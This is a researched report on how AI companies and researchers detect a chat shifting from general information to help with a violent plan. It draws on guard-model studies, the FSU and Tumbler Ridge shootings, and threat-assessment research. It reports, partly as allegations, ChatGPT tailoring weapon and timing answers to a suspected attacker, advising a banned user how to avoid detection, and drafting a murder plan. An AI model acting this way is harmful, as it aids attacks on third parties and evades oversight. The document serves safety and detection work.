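# Detecting the Shift from General Information to Operational Help in AI Conversations

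## What is the difference between giving information and helping with a plan?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions on almost any subject, and a small number of the people who ask are preparing to hurt someone. They may need only ordinary facts about an address, a timetable or a building, so a chatbot that answers their questions one at a time can end up helping with a crime. The problem drew wide attention after shootings at Florida State University in 2025 and in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in 2026, because the suspected attackers had used ChatGPT beforehand. AI companies and outside researchers now try to detect when a conversation shifts from general information to help with a plan, while it is still under way.

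General information and operational collaboration are the two ends of a range. General information means facts or explanations that serve many purposes and are not tailored to any one person's plan, such as an account of how hospitals organise their shifts. Operational collaboration means help tailored to a particular harmful plan, such as help in choosing its target, place, time or means. If a man has said he wants to hurt a named nurse, working out for him when she will walk to her car is operational collaboration. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) draws a similar line. It allows neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out "detailed, operational instructions" that could facilitate harm.

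Most replies fall somewhere between giving information and helping with a plan, and the amount of detail in a reply is a poor guide to where it falls. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorted requests by the form of help the user wants: an explanation, a recommendation, a plan, a diagnosis of a problem, an improvement to an existing method, or a reworking of supplied text. It tested 20 language models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The models were most consistently safe on requests for plans. They were noticeably less so on explanations and troubleshooting, where an account of how something works or why it fails can be useful to an attacker even if it contains no instructions. When requests were ambiguous, replies that stayed on the risky topic but kept to generalities were also often unsafe. Replies that turned the request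 into a safer task and answered that task concretely were unsafe much less often. Another language model graded the replies, so the exact rates should be read with some caution, but the pattern explains why the definition of operational collaboration depends on whether a reply fits a plan, since even a vague reply can fit one quite well.

### Planning details and intent

Planning details are the target, place, time and means of an intended act, as they appear in a conversation. Intent is separate from these details. One user may write that he would like to kill his brother, which gives intent and a target, and then ask for help with an unrelated job application. Another may ask about a named person's street and working hours without saying why.

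A user's stated intent can change how an AI should respond, even when the information requested is the same. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave, gives an example. If a user asks how to whittle a knife, Claude should explain. If the user asks how to whittle a knife so that he can kill his sister, Claude should refuse, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if he then claims to be joking.

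People rarely state their purpose so plainly, and a chatbot cannot check the purposes they do state. Anthropic suggests treating the reply as a policy by imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message and choosing the reply that works best for all of them. Most people who ask which household products are dangerous to mix are curious or careful, the facts are easy to find, and a refusal would insult them, so Claude should answer. A request for step-by-step instructions calls for more hesitation because the wording itself is more suggestive of harm. Some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. The reasons people give still matter when Claude cannot verify them, because they make a harmless or a harmful reading more likely.

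### Two conversations that look alike

The exercise becomes harder when the thousand people send a series of messages and any harm lies in the combination. An invented example involves people-search sites, which compile public records and consumer data into profiles of individuals and sell access to them. The profiles often include addresses, phone numbers and the names of relatives.

Paul sends a chatbot five messages in one evening. He first asks how people-search sites get addresses and how current the addresses are. Then he names his former partner, Laura, and asks what such a site would show about her. Next he asks what her new neighbourhood is like, and after that, when the evening shift ends at the hospital where she works. In the last message, he writes that she ruined his life and is carrying on as if nothing had happened.

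Ruth also sends five messages. She left her former partner, Martin, because he beat her, and she wants to know how easily he could find her and at what hours she can go shopping without meeting him. She never tells the chatbot any of this. She first asks how people-search sites get addresses and how a person can have an entry removed. She then gives Martin's name and asks what such a site would show about him. In her third message, she asks what his new neighbourhood is like and how far it is from her own. In her fourth, she asks when the evening shift ends at the warehouse where he works. In her last, she writes that he ruined her life and carries on as if nothing had happened.

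The second, fourth and fifth messages are the same in both conversations except for names, pronouns and workplaces. The other two differ slightly, but either person could have written either version. Paul might want his own entry removed, and he might ask how far away Laura lives because he misses her. Nobody could tell from a single message which of them had sent it. The complete conversations give a little more evidence. Ruth asks about her own entry and her own neighbourhood, which suggests that she is protecting herself, whereas every question Paul asks after the first is about Laura. This is only a hint, since a stalker can ask about distances and an abuser can present himself as the injured party.

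The order of Paul's messages also matters. The target appears in the second message, the place in the third and the time in the fourth. The means never appear, and his grudge comes last. If the chatbot has told him when the shift ends, it gave its most useful reply before he had shown any hostility. In that case, the fourth turn may already have been the closure turn, the first turn at which the reply would give the user enough to carry out the harmful aim.

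Both users are realistic. *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing*, from the American advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes how journalists at the news site Futurism got home addresses from the chatbot Grok, which attributed at least some of them to a data broker. Abusive people have used such brokers for decades to find their victims. Ruth's position is common too. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a World Health Organization figure that partner violence affects about one in four women who have ever had a partner. A company that refused everyone who asked questions like Paul's would turn away many people like Ruth.

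### How a detector reads a conversation

Message-level detection judges each message or reply by itself. In the invented example, it would probably pass all ten messages, and if it were strict enough to stop questions about a named person's working hours, it would stop Ruth as well as Paul. Conversation-level detection judges each message or reply together with everything said before it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) favors this approach because a request that seems ordinary on its own may mean something very different beside earlier signs of harmful intent. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) likewise classifies the whole dialogue, because a user can spread an unsafe purpose over many turns.

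The judging tool is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) instructs a language model to read forum posts about stalking and harassment and label each writer as an abuser, a victim or neither, a task close to the problem of Paul and Ruth. The label "abuser" covers people who seek advice on how to stalk or intimidate someone and people who confess to having done so. Forum posts often tell a story, so they give the classifier more information than a bare question about a shift does.

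A guard model is a separate model that runs alongside a chatbot and is trained to label messages or conversations as safe or unsafe. *Defensive M2S* (2026) traces the approach to Llama Guard, which appeared in 2023 and sorted user prompts and chatbot responses into six categories of harm. Because a guard model is separate from the chatbot, a company can block or replace a reply without retraining the chatbot.

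One way to make detection cumulative is to keep a running score. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, built a system of this type to stop chatbots from helping people manipulate a partner or a date. At each turn a language model looks for signs of risk, and the system converts them into a score for that turn, *r*. It then updates a total, *c*, by shrinking the old total and adding the new score:

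*c*(now) = 0.85 × *c*(before) + *r*(now), and never less than zero.

The system ends the conversation when a single turn scores 5 or more, when the total reaches 6, or when one of several especially serious signs appears. If four consecutive turns score 2 each, the total runs 2, 3.7, 5.1 and 6.4, so the conversation ends at the fourth turn even though each turn scored well below 5. The factor of 0.85 makes earlier scores count for less as the conversation continues. This method would catch a slow approach like Paul's if each of his questions scored some points, but Ruth's questions would score nearly the same.

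### Two kinds of error

A detector can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of harmful conversations it fails to flag in time, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages or conversations it flags. Flagging Paul only at his fifth message, after he had learned when Laura's shift ends, would count as a miss because it would come too late.

Developers can nearly always make a detector miss fewer unsafe prompts by letting it flag more safe ones, and vice versa. In tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 1.83%. A rival detector rejected only one harmless prompt, but it also stopped fewer attacks. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark comparing 18 guard models, gives both error rates for each. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced models, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones. Those figures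 are for single prompts, so they do not show how the model would do on a conversation like Paul's.

Ruth's conversation is a hard negative, a harmless conversation that testers choose because it shares the vocabulary of harmful ones. HaloGuard 1.0 (2026) warns that many synthetic training sets contain too few such examples, and that a guard model relying on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also refuse legitimate questions. Tan and colleagues studied a similar problem by writing 1,000 five-turn conversations, half from people trying to manipulate someone and half from potential victims. In their main tests, they told the system which users were victims and exempted those users from blocking. Without that information, the system wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with one chatbot model and 5.2% with another. Unlike Ruth, those victims asked fairly openly for help in recognising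 pressure or protecting themselves, so a detector would probably find it harder to recognise her conversation as harmless.

### Intent, usefulness and likelihood

A detector could look for the user's intent, the usefulness of the replies, or the likelihood that somebody will act. One can be high while another is low, although all three are high in the most alarming conversations.

Intent and usefulness appear in different messages in Paul's conversation. His fourth message, the question about the shift, would trigger a detector of useful replies because the answer could be of great use to him, though the question reveals little about his intent. A detector of hostile intent would react at the fifth, his complaint about Laura, which reveals much more, even though a sympathetic reply would give him nothing he could use. *TRACE* (2026), a scoring scheme for multi-turn conversations unrelated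 to the guard-model benchmark of the same name, builds this distinction into its scale. A conversation scores at least 3 once the pattern of turns points in a harmful direction, even if a reply to the latest message would do no harm. It scores 4 only if a natural, helpful reply to that message would have to contain materially harmful content. Some guard models make a similar distinction. *Defensive M2S* describes WildGuard as treating the identification of malicious prompts and of risky responses as separate tasks.

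Ruth's case is the reverse. Knowing when Martin leaves work would be as useful for an ambush as knowing when Laura does, but Ruth doesn't want to ambush anyone. Usefulness also depends on what the user could have found without the chatbot. If the hospital publishes its shift times on its website, the reply saves Paul little more than a search. Anthropic calls this consideration counterfactual impact and lists it separately from the probability that a reply leads to harm.

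How likely someone is to cause harm depends more on the person than on what they write. Many people write bitter things about a former partner and do nothing, and a man who already knows where Laura lives and when she works may not need a chatbot. OpenAI assesses this risk separately from violations of its rules on violence. It can close an account for breaking those rules, but it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Its criteria for notifying them are flexible because a user who poses such a risk may never discuss the target, means and timing with ChatGPT.

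## What do real cases show about how a plan emerges in a chat?

Two mass shootings have left enough of a record to follow a suspect's conversations with ChatGPT roughly in order. The Florida record is much better because prosecutors released the logs. Most public information about the Tumbler Ridge conversations comes from court filings in which people suing OpenAI quote the passages that help their case. These quotations may be accurate, but they remain allegations, and outsiders cannot see what came before or after them. OpenAI's own statements have the opposite bias. Official findings are scarce. WTXL reports that the accused man in Florida is due to stand trial in June 2027, and JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes an inquest that will examine AI's role in the Canadian case.

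### Florida State University, April 2025

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five or six others (reports differ) near the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder. The local state attorney's office gave reporters more than 13,000 messages between him and ChatGPT, the earliest from March 2024, according to Orlando Weekly. The sequence below comes from those messages.

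For most of that year Ikner used ChatGPT as many students do, asking almost every day about homework, clothes, weight loss and dating. From late March 2024 he also told it about suicidal thoughts. WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) also describes his interest in political violence. In 2024 he asked whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing was justified, and he asked about the bomber again in August and October. In March 2025 he asked what terrorism is, how it relates to mass shootings, and whether the attackers at Columbine High School and Virginia Tech counted as terrorists. A history student could have asked any of these questions, and none of them named a place he might attack. He did ask how FSU handles suicides, but that question suggested a danger to himself.

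The conversation changed on the last morning. The night before, Ikner had written that God had given up on him. Now he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, the first reported question to connect violence with a real place. ChatGPT described the lockdown, news coverage and official condolences that would follow. Ikner asked about the most recent school shooting and then, at 9:27, how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention. About a minute later he asked the same question about FSU, and ChatGPT confirmed that the national media would cover such an attack.

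Later that morning Ikner asked how to operate two kinds of firearm, whether Florida has maximum-security prisons, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT named a period around lunch, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim*, which carries the first report on the logs, by the Tallahassee station WCTV. At 11:54 he asked his final question, about operating a weapon, and ChatGPT answered it. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) points out that the first shot came at 11:57, within the period ChatGPT had named.

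News reports based on the same logs order these last questions differently. WKMG ClickOrlando puts the student union question last, whereas Orlando Weekly and WCTV put the weapon question last. None of them gives a time for the student union question. The closure turn is therefore uncertain, because it depends on whether Ikner already had everything else he needed when he asked about the student union.

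The student union question is also the only one in the published messages where Ikner asked about a real place and a time together. He named the university but no time in his two questions about a shooting at FSU. Ikner could have found nearly all the answers elsewhere. News archives cover past shootings and the attention they received, and manufacturers explain the basic operation of their products. The student union has food and shops, so anyone who studied at FSU could have guessed that it fills up at lunchtime. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in its defence that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available in public sources and had not encouraged harm.

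That statement is probably right that the information was publicly available, but a chatbot can still fit public facts to a plan. In the logs, ChatGPT asked Ikner what he planned to use a firearm for so that it could recommend a suitable one, and minutes before the shooting it offered to "tailor" its answer if he had a different model. A shop assistant might say the same to any customer, but Ikner had spent part of the morning asking about a shooting on his own campus. WCTV found no sign in the logs that ChatGPT ever challenged him about this combination of questions, though at least once during the year it had told him about a suicide prevention hotline.

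Some of the early coverage listed Ikner's questions without the chatbot's replies. eWEEK's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims* (2026) warned that, without them, readers could not tell whether the logs showed operational help, an attempted refusal or mainly a record of the suspect's state of mind. The warning was sound, although WCTV and WKMG ClickOrlando had already quoted several replies. A list of questions can show what a user wanted to know and when, but not whether the chatbot helped or refused.

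People describe ChatGPT's replies very differently, even when the replies are available to read. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who has opened a criminal investigation, said that Ikner had sought advice on what time to go to campus to encounter more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). In the published log, Ikner asks when a building is busiest. Uthmeier inferred the purpose, which is reasonable after the shooting, but ChatGPT would have had to infer it beforehand. Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by a bystander injured by the gunfire, goes further and alleges that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT, which the logs cannot establish. The complaint also alleges that he uploaded pictures of weapons, which ChatGPT identified for him.

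### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded 27 people and killed herself. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company tried and failed to keep her chat logs out of public view. On 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the logs at length.

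Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports the plaintiffs' version of the earliest dated exchange, from spring 2025. Van Rootselaar allegedly told ChatGPT that she thought about carrying out a mass attack. ChatGPT replied that violent thoughts without any intention to act were more common than people realised. She disagreed, said that she enjoyed the thoughts, and added that she sometimes considered really doing bad things: "I just haven't." If the quotation is accurate, she corrected ChatGPT's harmless interpretation months before anyone died.

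Other alleged exchanges are undated in the published accounts. In one, she wrote that she had access to firearms, and ChatGPT answered that she was no longer just thinking and had "bridged fantasy and reality." That reply describes the shift that a detector is meant to find, but the conversation continued. In another exchange, she asked whether she should attack a large shopping mall in Edmonton and later wrote that she was going to do it. ChatGPT allegedly told her that it was taking her seriously and would not call the police. She also discussed a high-rise building in Calgary.

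In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated review system flagged the account for scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold and banned the account instead. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed this outline. OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about what the reviewers saw. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Verge that the logs showed no active or imminent planning of violence. The plaintiffs allege that a specialised team of threat assessors and counterterrorism professionals urged the company to call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that the company refused because the logs would have exposed it to liability. According to Canadian Press (2026), the RCMP has confirmed that OpenAI contacted its investigators after the shootings. OpenAI's chief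 executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for the failure to alert the police.

This dispute depends heavily on when the undated exchanges took place. If Van Rootselaar wrote before June 2025 that she was going to attack the mall, OpenAI's statement that the logs showed no active planning is hard to defend. If she wrote it afterwards, the reviewers never saw it, and the failure was not noticing that she had returned.

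She returned on a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. According to the plaintiffs' claims, summarised in ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), she told ChatGPT that OpenAI had closed her previous account over violent content, and it advised her on how to avoid detection. They say she went on discussing mass murder for months and received help with a technical problem in her equipment. Six months before the attack, according to Johnson, she asked whether people would idolise her for a mass shooting.

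The last exchange took place on the day of the attack, in a chat titled "School Shooting Timing". The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's final message to her explained when such attacks usually happen and why. On its own, the question could have come from a journalist or a criminology student. Anyone who had read the earlier conversations would have seen it differently, but most of them may have been months old and some were on another account.

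American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice and agreed not to call the police. A court has yet to test these charges, but if they are true, even a complete set of ChatGPT logs would contain only part of the planning.

### Cases with a thinner record

A North Carolina lawsuit describes something closer to pure operational help. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and meant to leave her with nothing. It then allegedly produced a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment. If the allegation is true, that reply was clearly not general information. The alleged order of events poses a harder problem for detection, because the woman would have first come across as a frightened wife,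 like Ruth in the invented example, and a system that exempts apparent victims from blocking could have exempted her.

Mother Jones describes two other cases, based on court documents. In Finland, a teenage boy who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare. He made hundreds of queries on subjects including mass killings and concealing evidence. A man from Pittsburgh pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women. He had relied on ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" to justify his thinking. He seems to have gotten approval from it rather than information, so a detector that looks only for planning details would have found little to flag.

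### When each detail appeared

The Florida and Tumbler Ridge accounts are full enough to show when intent and each planning detail first came up. The Florida entries come from the released logs, while the Tumbler Ridge entries are allegations that quote logs.

| | Florida State University (logs) | Tumbler Ridge (allegations) |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | No stated intention in the published messages; first question about a shooting at FSU on the morning of the attack | Spring 2025, as thoughts she enjoyed; later, undated, as a statement that she would attack a mall |
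| Target | Morning of the attack: people at the university | Undated: people at a mall and a high-rise, neither of which she attacked |
| Place | Morning of the attack: first the university, then the student union | Undated: Edmonton and Calgary; on the final day, schools in general |
| Time | Morning of the attack | Day of the attack |
| Means | Morning of the attack | Undated: access to firearms; later, on the second account, a problem with equipment |

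In the Florida case, all four planning details appeared within about two and a half hours, after more than a year of messages without any of them. An automatic system can block a reply in a fraction of a second, so it could have refused the later questions, but a human reviewer would have had very little time to read the conversation, judge it and reach the police. At Tumbler Ridge, the alleged warnings stretched over most of a year, which would have left enough time for human review.

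The Canadian case also shows that a named target can be misleading. The places Van Rootselaar allegedly named were hundreds of kilometres from the school she attacked. A report to the police in 2025 might have identified the right person but the wrong place. However, she had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, so the police could have looked for her there. A rule requiring a correct target, place, time and means before anyone acted would have failed in this case. OpenAI has since said that under its revised criteria it would refer the same account to the police.

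The order of the details also varied. Van Rootselaar allegedly stated her intent early and discussed the timing last. Ikner never stated any intent in the messages that reporters have published. The closest he came was a hypothetical question about how the country would react. These are only two cases, and one is known mostly through one side's lawyers, so it would be rash to treat either sequence as typical.

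### The problem of hindsight

These conversations became public because people died. Nobody has published the conversations of users who asked similar questions and then did nothing, so we can't tell from these cases how well any pattern predicts violence. The cases can show how often attackers asked about past shootings, for example, but to judge a detector we need to know what share of the people who ask about past shootings go on to attack someone. Suppose that five attackers and 5,000 harmless users had all sent the same sequence of messages. Only about one in a thousand of the people who fit that pattern would be an attacker, even though every attacker fit it. These numbers are invented, but ChatGPT handles more than 2.5 billion queries a day, according to OpenAI, as cited by Mother Jones, so many harmless users could send even a rare sequence of questions.

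Ikner's first question about FSU reads like the start of a plan in hindsight, though an anxious student might well have wondered that week what would happen if there were another shooting there. The university had already had one within the previous decade, and ChatGPT told Ikner that a school shooting had taken place elsewhere only two days earlier. The question about when the student union is busy is also ordinary, since people ask this kind of thing to avoid queues. The two questions together, with questions about firearms in between, are much harder to explain innocently. Measuring how much harder would require counting how often such questions appear together in other users' chats, and nobody outside OpenAI has the logs to do that.

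The messages quoted from each case are also a selection. Reporters chose perhaps a few dozen messages from more than 13,000, picking those that seemed to lead toward what happened later. Ikner's questions about the Oklahoma City bombing look like an early stage of a plan because readers know the outcome. In the full log, they appeared among questions about video games, haircuts and the American Civil War. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case had an even stronger reason to pick the worst passages.

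The June 2025 flag is the only piece of evidence to which this objection mostly doesn't apply. An automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and employees found it alarming enough to discuss calling the police before any of them knew what she would do, so hindsight did not create the warning. Hindsight may still exaggerate how clear the warning was, because the public does not know how many other accounts looked equally alarming to the same reviewers that summer, or what the people behind them went on to do. The decision not to call the police looks very poor if there were three such accounts, but more like an ordinary result of a difficult sorting job if there were 3,000 and no harm followed from the others.

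It is also unclear whether a call would have prevented the attack. Local police already knew of Van Rootselaar. They had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had removed guns from the house and later returned them. She had also been hospitalized against her will. A report from OpenAI would have added to these warnings, but it might have changed what the police did, since none of the earlier signs that Mother Jones lists was a stated wish to carry out a mass attack.

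The closest thing to a comparison group comes from threat assessment, the professional practice of judging whether a person who causes concern is moving towards violence. One practitioner told Mother Jones about roughly half a dozen recent cases in which chatbots had played a part, most involving a risk of violence at work. These cases are valuable because they came to attention without a completed massacre. But somebody was already worried about each of these people, so the cases also provide little evidence about the much larger number of users who write something dark to a chatbot and never worry anyone.

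## Which details suggest that talk has become a plan?

Threat assessors were trying to tell angry talk from preparation long before chatbots existed. Their practice grew out of the U.S. Secret Service's work on attacks against public figures, and schools and employers later adopted it. It deals with targeted violence, which the attacker plans ahead and commits for a purpose. Assessors have mostly worked from letters, remarks and behaviour, but they look for many of the same planning details that can appear in chat logs.

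### The FBI's three levels of threat

In *The School Shooter* (2000), an FBI guide for schools, O'Toole sorts threats into three levels. A low-level threat is vague, indirect or implausible. A medium-level threat is more concrete. Its wording suggests that the person has thought about how to carry it out, and it may hint at a place and time, but there is no strong sign of preparation. A high-level threat is direct, specific and plausible, and it suggests that the person has already taken steps, such as watching the victim. O'Toole's example gives the victim, motive, means, place and hour, and shows that the writer knows when the victim will be alone.

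Details suggest a more serious threat because they usually take thought and effort to assemble. Someone who gives none may only be venting. The details also have to be believable. O'Toole imagines a student who names a time and place for an explosion but says he will use a material that no student could obtain, and she rates that threat as less serious. Chatbots may weaken this reasoning somewhat, since a user can now get specific, plausible details with little effort.

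O'Toole writes that nobody has established a correlation between the emotional intensity of a threat and the risk that the person will act on it. One of her examples of emotional language is an accusation that the reader ruined the writer's life, and Paul and Ruth write almost exactly that in their last messages in the invented example. By this standard, Paul's question about when Laura's shift ends should worry an assessor more than his outburst.

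The rule that more detail means more danger comes from the FBI's nearly 25 years of experience with threats, a review of 18 school shootings and foiled attempts, and a symposium of 160 professionals. It is not based on tracking people who made detailed or vague threats to see which of them attacked. O'Toole acknowledges that it is almost impossible to predict acts as rare as school shootings.

### Making a threat and posing one

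The FBI's levels apply to threats, and Paul never threatens anyone. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Some people who make threats go on to pose one, many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one. Paul would pose a threat if he meant to wait for Laura outside the hospital, even if he had only asked polite questions.

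Fein and colleagues therefore tell investigators to look for "attack-related" behaviour, such as showing an interest in possible targets, following or approaching them, and obtaining or practising with weapons. Investigators should also ask whether the person knows the target's "daily comings and goings", which is what Paul is trying to find out. The target may change. Several would-be presidential assassins considered more than one person before they attacked, much as Van Rootselaar allegedly discussed places she never went to.

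The best-known evidence for this approach is *Assassination in the United States* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1999), a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. A paper from the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a British unit that deals with people obsessed with public figures, counts 74 incidents among them. About 45% were attacks and 54% were "near lethal approaches", so the study includes people who stopped short or were stopped, as well as those who attacked. Like the chatbot cases, it lacks a comparison group, which here would be people who took a worrying interest in a politician and then did nothing.

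Such studies find a difference in frequency, which some readers have mistaken for a rule about threats. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) warns against believing that there is no risk without a threat, or that people who threaten directly are harmless.

### What attackers did beforehand

*A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) covers 63 of the 160 active shootings the FBI identified in the United States between 2000 and 2013. It includes only cases with detailed police files and leaves out attacks that looked spontaneous. Two researchers coded each case separately on 104 variables, a third person read the same file, and the three then settled their disagreements.

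In the 34 cases where the researchers could determine the length of planning, 26 shooters (77%) had planned for a week or more. Preparation, which the study defines as obtaining the means, was often quicker. Only 46% of the shooters whose preparation time was known spent a week or more on it. In 40 of the 63 cases, the shooter specifically targeted at least one of the victims.

Few of the shooters seem to have gathered information about the target or the site. Nine watched or approached their target beforehand, and six researched the site. Silver and colleagues think this is because attackers usually chose places they already knew. In 46 cases the shooter had a connection to the site, often as a current or former employee or student. Shooters without a connection were more likely to research the site. A detector that relies on questions about a building may therefore catch outsiders but miss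 attackers who work there.

Direct threats were also an unreliable sign. Of the 40 shooters with a specific target, 22 had threatened or confronted that target, nearly always in person. Leakage, which means revealing a violent intention to a third party, deliberately or not, was about as common. Of the 63 shooters, 35 (56%) did this, and among those under 18, seven out of eight did. The leaked remarks often didn't identify a target. One shooter, for example, talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". Nobody who noticed leakage reported it to the police.

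Silver and colleagues call their study "purely descriptive" and warn against using its findings to predict violence, because they had no comparison group for most of the behaviours. They also excluded attacks that appeared spontaneous, so the study cannot show what share of all shootings involve a plan.

### Warning behaviours, with a comparison group

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues (2012) proposed eight warning behaviours that may precede targeted violence. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested the list by surveying 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone between 2015 and 2020. They compared the 133 who said they had later committed or attempted violence, ranging from a shove to homicide, with the 124 who said they had not.

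| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Violent (of 133) | Non-violent (of 124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | 91 | 23 |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | 89 | 38 |
| Identification | Identifying with earlier attackers, soldiers or police | 82 | 20 |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, as a test of ability | 83 | 19 |
| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity connected with the target | 86 | 21 |
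| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | 81 | 17 |
| Last resort | Desperation that seems to leave no other choice | 81 | 23 |
| Direct threat | Threatening the target | 111 | 91 |

Planning details belong mainly under pathway behaviour. About 68% of the violent group reported it, compared with 19% of the non-violent group, making it 3.7 times as common in the violent group. Direct threats were only 1.1 times as common. This comparison between groups supports the FBI's interest in concrete preparation better than any study of attackers alone could. However, nearly one in five people who never became violent had also done some research or planning.

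The survey has serious weaknesses. Respondents were paid $7.50 to describe their own past behaviour, and those who knew they had become violent may have remembered more warning signs. Everyone in the sample had made a threat, so the results may not apply to a user like Paul, who has made none. The survey also covered pathway behaviour in a single question, so it cannot show whether a named target is a stronger warning sign than a time or a place.

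The evidence on leakage is mixed. Leakage clearly separated the two groups in this survey, but Almond and colleagues also describe earlier research in which school shooters and terrorists leaked no more than the comparison groups. In a small German study reported by Meloy (2012), school shooters were much more likely than students who had only made threats to show five of the eight behaviours, including pathway and fixation but not leakage. Meloy also notes that in any averted case, nobody can know whether the person would have attacked if no one had intervened.

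Energy burst is the behaviour that most resembles a run of ordinary questions. A summary of the typology from the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services says that its activities count even if they are "relatively innocuous" in themselves. Both Paul's evening of questions about Laura and Ruth's about Martin would count.

### Applying threat assessment to chatbots

Work on chatbot conversations so far consists mostly of case descriptions and policy proposals. Practitioners told Mother Jones that a chatbot's tactical advice and flattery had sped up planning in some high-risk cases. Varga (2026) suggests in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* that counterterrorism officials' existing tools, including behavioural threat assessment, may not be enough for extremism that develops in conversations with AI.

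Leakage to a chatbot differs from leakage to a person. A friend may stay silent out of loyalty or disbelief, while a company can scan every message automatically. An AI-written summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes a man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI over messages about killing his former girlfriend. But people may also tell a chatbot things they would never tell a friend, including dark thoughts they have no wish to act on. A violent remark to a chatbot could therefore be weaker evidence than the same remark to a colleague, though nobody seems to have measured this.

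Referral criteria also differ in how much specificity they require. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 998 and 911* proposes that companies refer threats to the authorities when they are "credible, specific, and imminent" and a human has reviewed them. OpenAI told Canada's AI minister in February 2026 that it uses more flexible criteria. The FBI study gives OpenAI's position some support, since most shooters already knew the site and many already had the means, so they had little need to ask about either. But with flexible criteria, reviewers must rely more on their own judgement of the person and have less text to check it against.

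### The details one by one

Most questions about violence concern no particular person, so a named target is a meaningful detail. But people often look up individuals for ordinary reasons, such as checking a landlord before signing a lease, finding a lost relative or, like Ruth, learning whether someone dangerous lives nearby. A name is more worrying if the user then asks about that person's routine, and less so if the questions are about the user's own safety. The name may also be the wrong one, as the assassination cases show.

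Questions about a place are probably weaker evidence. People moving house ask what a neighbourhood is like, and visitors ask about the entrances and opening hours of public buildings. Such questions are stronger evidence if the user has no obvious reason to go to the place. But having an obvious reason is little reassurance, because 73% of the shooters in the FBI study had a connection to the site they attacked.

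Time matters partly because it makes a plan concrete. O'Toole places a rough indication of time at the medium level and gives an exact hour in her high-level example. Asking when a shift ends is more precise than asking when a hospital is busy, and it concerns fewer people. But people may have many innocent reasons to ask, such as offering someone a lift, arranging to collect a child or avoiding a former partner. There are also many innocent reasons to ask when a building is quiet.

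Questions about means are difficult to judge because the most dangerous objects often have lawful uses. Hunters and sport shooters ask about firearms, parents ask about poisons in the home, and novelists ask about many dangerous things. In the FBI study, 35% of the shooters already had a firearm, apparently not acquired for the attack, so they may not have needed to ask about getting one. Since preparation often took less than a week, a question about means may also come late, as it did in the Florida case.

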